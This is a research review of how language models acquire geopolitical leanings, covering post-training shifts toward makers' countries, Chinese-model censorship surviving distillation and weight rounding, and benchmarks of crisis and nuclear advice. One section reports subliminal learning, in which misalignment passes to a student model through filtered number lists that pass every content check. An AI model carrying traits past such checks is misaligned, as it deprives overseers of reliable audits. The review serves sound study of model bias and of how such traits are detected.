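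The researchers wrote 79 short scenarios about two countries in conflict. In one, a country shoots down a military aircraft that has entered its airspace, killing the crew. The aircraft's country blames a navigation error, while the other calls the incursion deliberate. Other scenarios concern sea boundaries, cyberattacks, spying and trade pressure. The researchers filled in the names of 28 pairs of countries and gave every scenario to the models in English, French and Chinese.

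Bladon and Bent swapped the order of the names to cancel out the effect of word order, and wrote versions with the roles reversed to cancel out sympathy for the victim. They also asked both which country had acted more justifiably and which had acted less justifiably. A model that favours China should name China for the first question and its opponent for the second. The main analysis uses the 31 scenarios where the answer switched in this way in at least 70% of the 42 model-language combinations. Lowering the threshold to 50% kept 75 scenarios and did not change the direction of the effects.

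The results are in log-odds, which measure how strongly a model leans as well as which way. They are the natural logarithm of the odds that the model favours China over its opponent:

log-odds = ln( *P*(China) / *P*(opponent) )

A score of 0 means the model is evenly split. A score of +1 means odds of about 2.7 to 1 for China, and −1 means the same odds against it. Each further point in either direction multiplies those odds by about 2.7.

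In English, Qwen 2.5 scored −0.15 as a base model and +2.91 after post-training. The first score means odds of 0.86 to 1, or a 46% chance of favouring China, which is not significantly different from an even split. The second means odds of about 18 to 1, or a 95% chance. The paper's abstract calls this an 18-fold shift, but 18 to 1 is the final odds. Because Qwen started slightly below even, its odds grew by a factor of about 21 (*e* to the power of 3.06).

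GLM and Baichuan also moved towards China, by 1.36 and 0.42, but Yi, another Chinese model, moved 0.25 away. The three Western families moved away from China by 0.72 to 2.04. Six of the seven families therefore moved in what Bladon and Bent call the maker's direction.

The scores changed considerably when the chat models had to explain their reasoning in one or two sentences before choosing:

| Chat model | Developer's country | Score when answering at once | Score after explaining |
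|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 | China | +2.91 | +0.84 |
| Baichuan 2 | China | +0.17 | −0.37 |
| GLM 4 | China | −0.10 | −2.47 |
| Yi 1.5 | China | −0.72 | −0.38 |
| Llama 3 | United States | −0.96 | −0.52 |
| Gemma 4 | United States | −1.01 | −4.65 |
| Mistral | France | −2.77 | −3.27 |

Qwen was the only model that clearly favoured China when it answered immediately. When it gave its reasons first, its odds for China fell to about 2.3 to 1, and the countries it chose split almost evenly. With reasons first, GLM went from nearly neutral to odds of about 12 to 1 against China. An officer who asks only for a ranking may therefore see a different leaning from a colleague who asks the same model to give its reasons first.

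Qwen's preference for China did not depend entirely on facts about the country. When Bladon and Bent replaced the real countries with invented ones, Qwen rated Chinese-sounding Zhaodong highest and English-sounding Bretherland lowest, while Mistral rated Bretherland highest. Telling Qwen to answer as neutrally as possible reduced its preference by 56% on one question and 36% on the other. Qwen favoured China about as strongly over airspace and trade as over the more sensitive subjects of sovereignty and nuclear programmes.

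### Does a model lean its maker's way?

Seven families are too few to settle whether post-training generally moves models in the maker's direction. If each family were equally likely to move either way, the probability that at least six of the seven would move in the maker's direction, or at least six against it, would be 16 in 128, or 0.125. Researchers usually want this probability to be below 0.05.

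A t-test, which also takes account of how far each family moved, gives a p-value of 0.032. The average shift was 1.16 in the maker's direction, and only one family moved the other way, by a small amount. But the test assumes that shifts follow a roughly bell-shaped distribution, and seven shifts are too few to check that.

The result also depends on GLM, whose base model already had much stronger preferences between countries than the other base models. Post-training weakened those preferences. Bladon and Bent suspect that GLM's developer had mixed chat-style examples into the supposed base model, in which case comparing it with the post-trained model does not show what post-training did. Without GLM, five of six families moved in the maker's direction, and the two tests give about 0.22 and 0.07.

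For the Western models, "the maker's direction" means only away from China, not towards the maker's own country. Mistral, the only French model, scored France at −1.46 in English and +0.45 in French, so it favoured France only when the prompt was in French. This comparison is uncertain because Mistral gave the two permitted answers a combined probability of just 9% in English, compared with 60% in French. The Western models' preference for other countries over China was weakest for the United States.

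All 14 models were small enough to run on one graphics card, with 7 to 9 billion weights each, and larger commercial models may behave differently. The scenarios also leave out Taiwan, Xinjiang, Hong Kong and Tiananmen, the topics on which Chinese developers face the most pressure.

Larger models have not consistently favored their makers' countries in other tests. In *PowerBench*, Martorell, Brau and colleagues (2026) sent 24 models, half American and half Chinese, requests for help in gaining power or taking it from others, and swapped the nationalities of the person asking and the person affected. American and Chinese models leaned the same way, although the team had expected models to side with their developers' countries. Both groups were somewhat more willing to help others take power from the United States than to help Americans take power from others. The effect was small. In the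 main comparison, refusal rates differed by at most 1.7 percentage points between the American and Chinese sides.

*Estimating the Geopolitical Preferences of Large Language Models* (2026) had four models vote on 5,555 resolutions of the UN General Assembly. Of the five permanent members of the Security Council, Russia had the voting record closest to those of GPT-5, Claude Sonnet and Gemini, and France had the closest to DeepSeek's. The United States had the record furthest from all four. The models often endorsed broad humanitarian or arms-control principles that Washington had rejected as part of a larger package, so this pattern does not make them pro-Russian.

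Developers' nationality seems to matter more on subjects that the Chinese government restricts. *How China-Origin Vision-Language Models Move from Refusal to Reframing in State Alignment* (2026) compared seven Chinese models that process images as well as text with two such models from elsewhere. The Chinese models framed their answers in line with the Chinese state's position 12.89% of the time, compared with 3.98% for the others. The gap was concentrated on politically sensitive subjects, which suggests deliberate restrictions rather than a general difference in training data. However, the comparison group had only two models, and both groups used this framing more often in Chinese than in English.

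### How both explanations can hold

The experiments by Waight and colleagues and by Bladon and Bent are compatible. Waight and colleagues changed the pretraining text and still saw the effect after post-training. Bladon and Bent left the text unchanged and measured how much stronger the leaning was after post-training. The questions also differed. A model's training data probably includes thousands of state-written pages about China's leaders, but it contains no record of an invented aircraft incident.

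The base models may also have had leanings that the multiple-choice test did not bring out. A base model's preferred letter after a question may be a poor guide to how it would write a full assessment, and Bladon and Bent accept that they can't rule this out. All seven of their base models also scored below zero on China, with six between −0.15 and −0.73. A score of −0.73 means odds of about 2 to 1 against China, a noticeable lean for a model described as near neutral.

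A formula for reinforcement learning shows how the two stages combine. In Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, the trained model's probability for an answer is the base model's probability multiplied by a term that grows with the reward. For two possible answers, A and B, this gives:

log-odds after = log-odds before + *β* × (reward for A − reward for B)

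The factor *β* sets how strongly the reward counts. If a base model gives missiles odds of 9 to 1 over artillery as the gravest threat, its log-odds score is 2.2. When both answers earn the same reward, post-training leaves those odds unchanged. If a higher reward for artillery subtracts 2.2 from the score, the odds become even, and if it subtracts 4.4, they become 9 to 1 for artillery. A supplier can therefore pass on a leaning from the training text by giving raters no reason to prefer either answer. Real post-training also uses other methods, so the formula is an approximation.

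The reward may also reflect pretraining. People can't rate every answer, so developers often train a reward model to predict what raters would prefer, and they usually build it from an existing language model. Christian and colleagues compared ten reward models built on Meta's Llama or Google's Gemma. Those built on Llama gave relatively high scores to words about individual achievement, and those built on Gemma to words about relationships. Earlier work by some of the same researchers included a Llama and a Gemma reward model that one developer had trained on the same ratings. When the two models scored one-word answers to a question about the greatest thing ever, the Llama model scored variants of "Freedom" highest and the Gemma model variants of "Love".

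Christian and colleagues then trained their own pairs on identical ratings. The gap narrowed early in training but did not close, though more ratings made it smaller. It seemed to take about 100,000 comparisons to offset the difference between Llama and Gemma, and even that many did not close the gap with reward models built on Qwen. None of these values were geopolitical. If geopolitical values behave the same way, some of what post-training adds could come from the text that the reward model's base model was trained on, without any rater having chosen it. The title of Bladon and Bent's paper therefore overstates the role of humans.

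When a model's training data is public, researchers can trace a leaning through the stages of training. *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2025) studies OLMo 3, whose developer has released its data and intermediate versions. On eight policy issues, such as migration and welfare, the base model's positions already correlated at about 0.91 with those in its pretraining text. Left-leaning documents outnumbered right-leaning ones by 1.8 to 1 in the main pretraining dataset and by 6.3 to 1 in the first post-training dataset. Post-training therefore mostly strengthened positions the model already had. The evidence is a correlation across only eight issues, all in English, and none concerns rivalry between states.

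Vo, Dang and colleagues (2026), in *Deep and shallow biases in language models*, asked the same model family for 4,442 arbitrary choices, such as a random popular butterfly. They called a bias deep if the model kept giving the same answer when the question appeared in 30 everyday situations, and shallow if the answer depended on the original wording. Between pretraining and the last stage of post-training, deep biases rose from 9.8% to 12.6% of the questions, and shallow ones from 8.0% to 38.9%. If geopolitical leanings follow this pattern, a state that does its own post-training could remove many of the shallow ones but would keep most of the deep ones, which recur across its staff's questions. Nobody has yet run this test on geopolitical questions.

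*Value Drifts* (2025) traced the values of Llama 3 and Qwen 3 models through post-training and found that the first stage, in which a model imitates chosen examples, generally sets its values. Later training on people's preferences between answers rarely changed them. Bladon and Bent could not separate the effects of the two stages because the developers they studied disclose too little about their methods.

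### Who decides what counts as a good answer

The people who write examples and rate answers have the most direct influence on post-training. In *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) took American survey questions on which two groups disagreed, such as Democrats and Republicans, and trained base models on mixtures of the two groups' majority answers. On the subjects covered in training, models generally sided with the larger group more often than its share of the examples would predict. When the models reasoned before answering, their answers came closer to the training mixture. A supplier that recruits most of its raters in its own country could therefore produce a strongly one-sided model without intending to, though later training can sometimes restore the balance.

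Companies also write down what they want from their models. Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, tells the model to give balanced information on contested political questions and, by default, not to volunteer its own opinions. Anthropic uses the document to create training examples and to rank possible answers. As Martorell and colleagues note, Anthropic also says its models should not help anyone concentrate power illegitimately, and OpenAI says its models should not erode civic participation. An ally can read these documents before it buys. But the constitution covers Anthropic's general-access models, and the company says some specialised models don't fully fit it, so a defence ministry can't assume the constitution describes the model it receives. A rule about balance between political parties also doesn't settle whether missiles matter more than coastal guns.

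China's government sets some of these aims by law. Its Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, in force since August 2023, require providers to uphold "core socialist values" and prohibit content that harms the country's image or undermines national unity. They also require providers to use lawful data sources for training and give data labelers clear rules. *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* describes such rules as an extension of the government's existing internet censorship. *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) traces that system to the 2017 Cybersecurity Law and to rules on online content from 2020.

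The Interim Measures apply to services for the public in mainland China, so they do not cover a model that a company offers only abroad, but they can still affect models used in other countries. *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* reports that DeepSeek's R1 shows signs of censorship in several languages and that models distilled from it show them too. A filter on DeepSeek's website could not cause this in the distilled models, which suggests that the restrictions are in the weights. A foreign ministry that downloads such a model may therefore get the restrictions too, even though Chinese law never required them for its use.

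The US government has instead used its purchasing power. In July 2025, President Trump signed an executive order, "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", which tells federal agencies to buy only language models that are truthful, acknowledge uncertainty and are ideologically neutral. Neutrality here means that developers must not deliberately build partisan judgements into a model's answers unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. Vendors can meet the disclosure part of this requirement by publishing, for example, the standing instructions they give a model or their test results. The order does not regulate what companies sell to anyone else, and it allows exceptions for national security systems.

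The order also defines bias, with "diversity, equity, and inclusion" as its main example. An allied government might define it differently. If a company trains one model for all its customers and adjusts it to satisfy Washington, allies will get a model that follows the American definition of neutrality. The order doesn't require this, and a company could instead make a separate version for federal agencies.

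The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic in 2026 was mostly about terms of use, but it also shows that a government may object to priorities in a model from its own country. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, told CNBC in March that Anthropic's policy preferences were built into Claude through its constitution and would "pollute" the military's supply chain.

The parties to a contract can quickly rewrite a term that one of them objects to, but a preference in a model's weights remains until someone retrains or replaces the model. Michael complained about a risk and did not identify a military decision that Claude's training had changed. Anthropic said its contractual limits had not affected a single government mission. The Pentagon could at least read the constitution it objected to. Raters' instructions and the mix of training examples also shape a model's answers, but suppliers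 seldom publish either, so a smaller ally may not know there is anything to object to.

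## What survives when one country builds on another's model

A state that dislikes the priorities in a foreign model can fine-tune it or distil it into a model of its own. Some European developers have instead pretrained new models, which costs far more.

### Two ways to start from a foreign model

Fine-tuning requires open weights, which the developer has published for anyone to download. The new model starts as an exact copy of the old one. If the new training examples have no bearing on a subject, they do little to change the model's answers about it, so the original developer's choices tend to remain. The coastal state's contractor could therefore teach a model the local language without changing its ranking of missiles above guns.

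In distillation, a new model (the student) learns to reproduce the outputs of the original model (the teacher) and needs nothing else from it. If those outputs are only answers to mathematics problems, they contain few opinions about Taiwan for the student to copy. Developers who have the teacher's weights can also train the student on the probability the teacher gave to every possible next word. If the teacher gives "missiles" 90% and "guns" 10%, an ordinary example usually shows the student only the word "missiles", while this method also shows it both probabilities. The student usually starts from an existing model too, so it can inherit leanings from two suppliers.

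Developers sometimes distil a model without meaning to. In a statement reproduced in Stanford CRFM's *DeepSeek Transparency Report*, the Chinese company DeepSeek says it trained its V3 base model only on web pages and e-books. Some of those pages contained many answers from OpenAI's models. A state that builds on DeepSeek may therefore also take on some of an American company's choices.

### Singapore's SEA-LION

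AI Singapore, a government-funded programme, develops the SEA-LION models for Southeast Asian languages. Singapore is not an ally of China, but its programme shows how a state builds on a foreign model. The programme replaced Meta's model with Alibaba's Qwen, according to TechNode's *Singapore's national AI program drops Meta model and switches to Alibaba's Qwen* (2025). It did not commit itself to China, however, as another variant of SEA-LION's fourth version uses Google's Gemma, according to Google DeepMind's *AI Singapore*. Leslie Teo, who directs AI products at AI Singapore, told Computer Weekly that working with Alibaba would help give the region AI that is open, affordable and locally relevant.

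Alibaba had pretrained the underlying Qwen model on 36 trillion tokens (words or parts of words). The Singaporean version was trained on another 100 billion tokens in Southeast Asian languages, or about one for every 360 in the original training. That ratio probably understates the influence of the added text, since Waight and colleagues shifted Llama 2's answers about China with only 6,400 articles. But those articles were about the subjects of the questions, and unrelated text, such as a Thai cookery site, would do little to change an answer about the South China Sea.

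The current generation depends more heavily on Alibaba. According to the model card for *Qwen-SEA-LION-v4.5-27B-IT*, last updated in May 2026, AI Singapore built the model from Alibaba's 27-billion-weight Qwen and trained it on the outputs of another Alibaba model, a Qwen with 397 billion weights. The starting model already had adjustable reasoning modes, which suggests that Alibaba had post-trained it. This matters because Bladon and Bent found a strong preference for China in an older Qwen only after post-training.

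No published evidence shows whether SEA-LION has kept any such preference. AI Singapore tested the model on translation, reasoning, cultural knowledge and following instructions, among other things, but the model card lists no test about disputes between states. AI Singapore also warns in the card that the model "has not been aligned for safety" and leaves that work to whoever uses it. The fine-tuning covered English and seven regional languages, but not Chinese, one of Singapore's official languages.

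Researchers could run a fairly easy test by asking both variants of the fourth version, and the original Gemma and Qwen, the same questions about regional disputes. If the variants' answers differed as much as the originals' did, the regional training would have left the suppliers' leanings largely in place.

### How often Chinese models repeat state narratives

The US government has measured some of these leanings in the models that others build on. In 2025, the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested three DeepSeek models and four American ones, and found that the DeepSeek models echoed four times as many inaccurate or misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American models. TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* reports that DeepSeek's V3.1 did so in 5% of its English answers and 12% of its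 Chinese ones, compared with 2 to 3% for the American models.

In November 2025 the centre tested Kimi K2 Thinking, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, with a larger set of questions, so the scores are not comparable with the earlier ones for DeepSeek. Evaluators scored each answer by the share of the party's talking points on the subject that it agreed with, so an answer that agreed with one of four would score 25%. Kimi averaged about 26% in Chinese and 7% in English, and CAISI describes its censorship in Spanish and Arabic as minimal. A Spanish-speaking ministry that tested Kimi only in Spanish would see almost none of the censorship its analysts might encounter when using it in Chinese.

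CAISI has an interest in the outcome. President Trump's AI Action Plan directs it to evaluate Chinese models and to look for "malign foreign influence". When it published the DeepSeek results, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said they showed "why relying on foreign AI is dangerous and shortsighted". For an American ally, American models are foreign AI too, but the published scores cover only Chinese narratives, so the ally can't use them to learn how often any of these models repeats Washington's. University researchers have also found that Chinese models favour Beijing's positions, but CAISI's exact rates depend on which questions and talking points it chose.

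CAISI has not reported such rates for every Chinese model since. Its 2026 evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro covers capability and cost, and its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) also covers security and safeguards against misuse. Neither includes a score for state narratives, so a government considering these models would have to run that test itself.

### How much censorship DeepSeek's distilled models inherited

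DeepSeek's R1, a reasoning model from January 2025, offers the best chance to follow a leaning from one model to the next, because its developer and others built several models from it. Naseh, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025), in *R1dacted*, collected about 10,030 English prompts on sensitive Chinese subjects that R1 would not answer properly. They left out any prompt that one of three American models flagged as unsafe, so that ordinary safety rules would not count as political censorship. In 97.3% of cases, R1 skipped its usual reasoning and gave a stock answer favourable to China. In the rest, it refused. The researchers then gave the same prompts to related models:

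| Model | Relation to R1 | Prompts censored |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 | Original | 100%, because the researchers chose the prompts this way |
| DeepSeek V3 | General-purpose model that contributed to R1's training | 13.4% |
| Six distilled models | Qwen or Llama models trained on about 800,000 examples from DeepSeek | 0.15 to 0.30% |
| R1 1776 | R1 retrained by the American company Perplexity | 0% |

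The distilled models learned R1's way of reasoning but hardly any of its censorship. Most of the censorship that remained concerned the 1989 killings around Tiananmen Square, so Naseh and colleagues suspect that a few censored answers slipped into the training examples.

To test what would happen if a developer included such answers, they then fine-tuned a small Qwen model on 1,000 reasoning examples plus some censored answers about Taiwan. With 10 censored answers added, the model censored its responses to 82% of new questions about Taiwan. With 30, it censored 95.5%, or 191 of 200. Scores on mathematics and science tests barely changed, so a buyer who checked only the model's competence would not have noticed the censorship. It also spread to other sensitive subjects that the added answers did not mention.

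Other evidence suggests that the distilled models inherited more than the table shows. In *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models*, Rager, Wendler and colleagues (2025) built a program that searches for subjects a model refuses to discuss. They found that the largest distilled model, built on Meta's Llama, refused several subjects sensitive to the Chinese Communist Party. Naseh and colleagues had recorded censorship by the same model on only 0.15% of their prompts. *Information Suppression in Large Language Models* (2025) also cites a study that found far more censorship in the Qwen-based distilled models than the paper's own audit found in R1.

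Part of the disagreement may come from what researchers count as censorship. *Information Suppression in Large Language Models* sent 646 sensitive topics to the full R1 and got an error or an empty reply for only 12, but found substantial censorship in the content of the answers. A test that looks for refusals and stock phrases can miss a fluent answer that omits the main fact. The low rates in the table therefore show that R1's most obvious censorship mostly didn't survive distillation, but they don't rule out a subtler slant.

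### Traits hidden in number sequences

A state that distils a foreign model could delete any of the teacher's answers that express an opinion. Cloud, Le and colleagues found in *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data* (2026) that this may not be enough, because the remaining answers can still pass on the teacher's traits. They call this subliminal learning, and first described it in *Subliminal Learning* (2025).

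Researchers told a teacher model, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 nano, that it loved owls, and then had it continue lists of numbers. They discarded any of its 30,000 replies that broke a strict number format and kept a random 10,000 of the rest. They then fine-tuned a fresh copy of the same model on these numbers and asked it for its favourite animal in 50 different ways. The copy named the owl 12% of the time before training and more than 60% afterwards. Numbers from a teacher that was told nothing about owls did not have this effect.

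Harmful behaviour passed from teacher to student in the same way. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on insecure computer code, which makes a model misbehave well beyond programming. They then had it write lists of numbers, from which they removed 34 numbers with bad associations, such as 666. A student trained on the lists gave harmful answers to neutral questions almost 10% of the time, compared with less than 1% for students of well-behaved teachers. In a more realistic version, the teacher wrote out solutions to school mathematics problems. The researchers kept only correct solutions that another model judged harmless, yet the student gave harmful answers about 8% of the time.

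The effect usually disappeared when the teacher and student came from different base models. Among four OpenAI models, only GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o passed preferences to each other, and these two reportedly began from the same weights. GPT-4.1 nano and a small Qwen model did not reliably influence each other. This suggests that the numbers did not contain a coded message about owls, because other models should have been able to learn from one too.

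Cloud and colleagues also proved a theorem that helps explain this. Suppose a teacher and a student start with identical weights, and the teacher takes one small training step towards some goal. If the student then takes a small step towards imitating the teacher's outputs, on any material, the student cannot move away from the teacher's goal, and it moves closer unless the two steps are at right angles, which is rare.

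A toy model with two weights shows why. The first weight sets the strength of the model's preference for owls, and the sum of both weights is its answer to an unrelated question. The teacher and student both start with weights of 1 and 1, so both answer 2. Training the teacher to prefer owls more raises its first weight to 1.1, which changes its answer to the unrelated question to 2.1. Training the student to match that answer raises both its weights equally, to 1.05, which strengthens its preference for owls even though its training data included nothing about them. A student that started with weights of 2 and 0.5 would answer 2.5, so training it to match the teacher would lower both weights by 0.2 and weaken its preference for owls.

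The condition matters to allies that standardise on one base model, which makes it easier to share tools and data but also makes subliminal learning possible. Suppose the supplier fine-tunes that model on its own doctrine and has it write thousands of solved logistics problems. The user state checks the problems, finds no doctrine in them and fine-tunes its own copy on them. The copy might still move towards the supplier's priorities. The experiments suggest that this hidden effect would probably not occur if the user state had chosen a different base model, though that model could still learn any priority the problems stated openly.

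SEA-LION's teacher and student are both Qwen models, but of different sizes and generations, and models in one family do not necessarily share starting weights. GPT-4.1, for example, did not reliably pass preferences to its smaller versions. But Cloud and colleagues warn that the effect can also occur between models that developers have already trained to behave alike, a common practice in the industry.

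None of these experiments involved a geopolitical leaning. The effect was also less consistent in Qwen and Gemma than in OpenAI's models, and some animal preferences did not pass on at all. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) attributes the effect to LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that uses less compute because it leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of added ones. OpenAI does not disclose how its fine-tuning service works, so the strongest results are hard to check. If this explanation is right, a state might avoid the effect by fine-tuning all the weights. The theorem applies beyond LoRA, but it covers only one small training step and does not predict the size of the effect after thousands of steps.

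### Retraining R1 to answer

Perplexity's R1 1776 is the best-known attempt to remove a government's restrictions from a model. According to Naseh and colleagues, Perplexity identified about 300 censored topics and retrained R1 on 40,000 prompts about them in several languages. Perplexity's *R1 1776* describes a test with more than 1,000 examples, in which people and language models judged whether answers were evasive or sanitised. The company reports that the new model reasons as well as the original.

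The retraining achieved its aim with 40,000 prompts, a tiny dataset compared with those used in pretraining. R1 1776 censored none of the 10,030 prompts that R1 had censored.

But a model that answers every question is not necessarily accurate. Naseh and colleagues got the original R1 to answer most of the prompts, then asked two OpenAI models whether its answers or R1 1776's were more accurate. GPT-4.1 rated the original more accurate in 58% of cases and o3 in 62.5%. According to GPT-4.1, one of R1 1776's answers wrongly described the dissident Qin Yongmin as a student leader in the 1989 protests. Language models can misjudge Chinese history, so these percentages are only a rough guide. An ally that adopted R1 1776 would rely on both R1's developer and the American company that decided what a factual answer about China looks like.

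Some of the censorship also came back. Rager and colleagues tested a smaller R1 1776, built on Llama, and found that the censorship stayed removed in the model's ordinary form. But when its weights were rounded to take up less memory, the model again refused questions in line with the party's positions. One plausible explanation is that the retraining had moved some weights only slightly and that rounding cancelled part of the change. Many organisations run rounded models to save on hardware. CAISI tested a rounded GLM-5.2 because that seemed to be the version its developer offers to users. An armed force that ran a model on a vehicle or ship would have even more reason to use a rounded version, and a test of the unrounded model would not cover it.

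### Removing a leaning or hiding it

A leaning is hidden rather than removed if a small change, such as rounding the weights or rewording a question, brings it back. By that standard, in the smaller model, Perplexity's retraining hid at least part of R1's censorship.

Developers can hide facts in the same way. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (2026) questioned Chinese open-weight models about subjects they normally censor and compared the answers with known facts. The models sometimes gave correct information that they denied or avoided in other answers, so their training had suppressed some facts without erasing them from the weights. This helps anyone who wants to undo the censorship, because the knowledge can still be recovered. It is also a reason to doubt that the next round of training will completely erase the censorship.

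*Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) describes R1's censorship as neither a removable layer over a neutral model nor a permanent part of it. Some developers have reduced political refusals by fine-tuning R1 on factual answers. Others report removing them, with little loss of ability, by editing or compressing the weights most closely linked to censorship. Compression can weaken censorship when developers target particular weights, but the general rounding that Rager and colleagues tested brought some censorship back.

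All of these successes concern subjects that people already knew were censored. To find out how much a search for unknown ones would miss, Rager and colleagues ran their program on Tulu 3, a model whose developer has published the 36 types of request it was trained to refuse. The program found about five sixths of them. Asking the model what it refused to discuss found almost as many, but asking the distilled R1 model did not reveal its politically sensitive topics. The program also looks only for refusals, so it would not flag a model that answers every request but ranks missiles above guns.

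A perfect test result supports only a narrow conclusion. If a model shows a fault in a proportion *r* of questions, the chance that *n* independent questions all miss it is (1 − *r*)<sup>*n*</sup>. That chance falls to 5% when *r* is about 3/*n*. R1 1776's clean record on 10,030 prompts therefore gives 95% confidence that it censors fewer than about 0.03% of questions like those. The figure assumes that the questions are independent, although many of them overlap, and it does not apply to other kinds of question. A state could retrain a foreign model to answer questions about Taiwan and Tiananmen without censorship and still not know how the model would rank military threats off the state's own coast.

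## How models differ in military and foreign-policy advice

In the published tests closest to the coastal state's question, researchers ask models what a government should do in a crisis. They can then compare the advice from different models, and the advice one model gives to different countries. None of these tests followed a recommendation through to a commander's decision, so they measure the models' advice but not whether anyone acts on it.

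### An early test with 400 scenarios

Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2025), in *Critical Foreign Policy Decisions (CFPD)-Benchmark*, tested seven models on 400 expert-written scenarios about escalation, intervention, cooperation and alliances. The team came from CSIS, a Washington think tank, and the company Scale AI. In one scenario, a state has declared a border treaty void and wants the natural resources in the disputed area, but its neighbour considers the matter settled. The model must recommend that the state either accept its neighbour's position or quickly send troops to occupy the area. The scenarios left the countries blank so that the researchers could pose the same choice for China against Russia or Germany against France. Filling in the blanks produced 66,473 questions.

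All seven models showed some country-specific bias. They often recommended more escalation and intervention to the United States and Britain than to China and Russia. When the only choices were force or no force, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2 72B recommended force to the United States and Britain more than half the time. No model did so for China, India or Russia. The same model might therefore give more aggressive advice to a planner who named Britain in the prompt than to one who named Russia.

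Some scenarios suited only certain countries, which could have distorted this comparison. The results hardly changed when the researchers repeated the analysis using only the scenarios that their five main countries shared.

The models' choices also depended on the options they were given. Gemini was among the more escalatory models when it had to choose between force and no force, but when it could also threaten force, it mostly did that. With three options, the small version of Meta's Llama 3.1 chose force at a 26% higher rate than the large version. The seven models differed by a statistically significant amount only in the escalation scenarios.

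### Nuclear crises

The same two organisations later tested newer models more thoroughly. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) uses 151 scenarios, of which 76 concern how far to escalate a crisis and 25 each concern arms control, stopping another state's nuclear programme, and whether to build nuclear weapons. The researchers turned these into 9,514 prompts by changing the countries and adding sentences. They put every prompt to each of eight models five times, shuffling the options each time, and collected 380,560 responses.

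The five options in the escalation scenarios are no escalation, threatening conventional force, using conventional force, threatening nuclear force, and using nuclear force. In one scenario, Chinese conventional strikes have destroyed half of the American nuclear arsenal during a war. Gemini recommended a nuclear threat, on the grounds that this would set a clear red line without starting a nuclear war.

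The main measure is how often a model chose either of the two nuclear options. A model that picked at random would do so 40% of the time.

| Model | Developer's country | Chose nuclear threat or use | All five runs agreed | Runs mixed nuclear and non-nuclear answers | Declined arms-control cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERNIE 4.5 | China | 8% | 49% | 17% | 41% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | United States | 10% | 36% | 20% | 48% |
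| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | United States | 10% | 47% | 17% | 54% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | United States | 13% | 72% | 13% | 69% |
| GPT-5.2 | United States | 15% | 47% | 21% | 44% |
| Qwen3-235B | China | 16% | 37% | 27% | 52% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | China | 20% | 25% | 42% | 53% |
| GLM-4.7 | China | 23% | 31% | 34% | 72% |

Almost all the nuclear answers were threats. No model recommended using nuclear weapons in more than 2% of its answers, and Claude never recommended it. Gemini recommended nuclear use more often than any other model, but it also chose no escalation most often, in 58% of its answers.

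Of the 28 possible pairs among the eight models, 27 differed significantly in their answers on escalation. Ten pairs differed significantly on arms control, five on stopping another state's programme and none on building nuclear weapons, which every model advised against at least 99% of the time. A buyer can't infer a model's advice on one subject from its advice on another. Claude, for example, was among the more restrained models in a crisis but declined arms-control cooperation more often than five of the others.

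All five runs agreed on only 43% of the escalation prompts. Even a model that gave its most common answer 84% of the time on every prompt would give five matching answers on only about 43% of prompts. But it would give at least four matching answers on about 83% of prompts, compared with the 67% observed. The models were therefore consistent on some prompts and split almost evenly between answers on others.

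On 24% of escalation prompts, a model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. An officer who asks only once can't tell whether the answer would change on another run. For DeepSeek, 78% of nuclear answers came from prompts like these, so much of its high score reflects inconsistency rather than a settled preference for nuclear threats.

### Does the maker's country predict the advice?

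The models with the lowest and highest nuclear rates, ERNIE and GLM, are both Chinese, so a buyer could have predicted little from the developer's country alone. On average, the four Chinese models chose nuclear options more often (16.8%) than the four American ones (12.0%). But dividing the eight models at random into two groups of four would produce a gap at least that large in 16 of the 70 possible divisions. Jensen and colleagues chose not to pool models by country because models from one country also differ in size, release date and safety training.

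CSIS had earlier drawn a stronger conclusion in *Hawkish AI?*, which added DeepSeek-V3 to the foreign-policy test and described a "troubling tendency" towards escalation that DeepSeek shared with other Chinese models such as Qwen2. Two American models, Gemini 1.5 Pro and the small Llama 3.1, also had this tendency, as CSIS's later commentary, *The AI Escalation Danger Trump and Xi Must Address*, acknowledges. Qwen2 chose the escalatory option almost 45% of the time, and the two American models were about as escalatory.

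American and Chinese models thus lean the same way in crisis advice, as they did on the requests for power that Martorell and colleagues tested. On other tasks, the developer's country matters more. *Bias in the East, Bias in the West* (2026) used 36,000 prompts asking American and Chinese models to write about 60 political issues. On American governance and foreign policy, a model's origin predicted its bias better than the prompt's language did. On issues related to China, especially sovereignty and human rights, language had the larger effect. An American and a Chinese model might therefore give a ministry similar recommendations in a crisis but quite different briefings on the American policy behind it.

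### Different advice for different states

In the nuclear benchmark, the country receiving the advice made a larger difference than the choice of model. On average, the models recommended threatening or using nuclear weapons in 31% of answers when advising North Korea and 10% when advising the United States. The rate was 14% for Britain and 17% for both France and Russia, so the countries did not divide into Western and non-Western groups. GLM's rate varied most, from 10% for Israel to 55% for North Korea.

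Allies that share a model would not receive the same advice. All four American models recommended nuclear options more often to France than to the United States, by 4 to 8 percentage points. The Chinese models also recommended them more often to France.

These results seem to conflict with the 2025 test, in which the United States and Britain received the most forceful advice. But the earlier test mostly measured conventional force, and a country with strong conventional forces may have less reason to make a nuclear threat. The two tests also used different models. Neither test supports a general rule that models push Western states towards war or hold them back.

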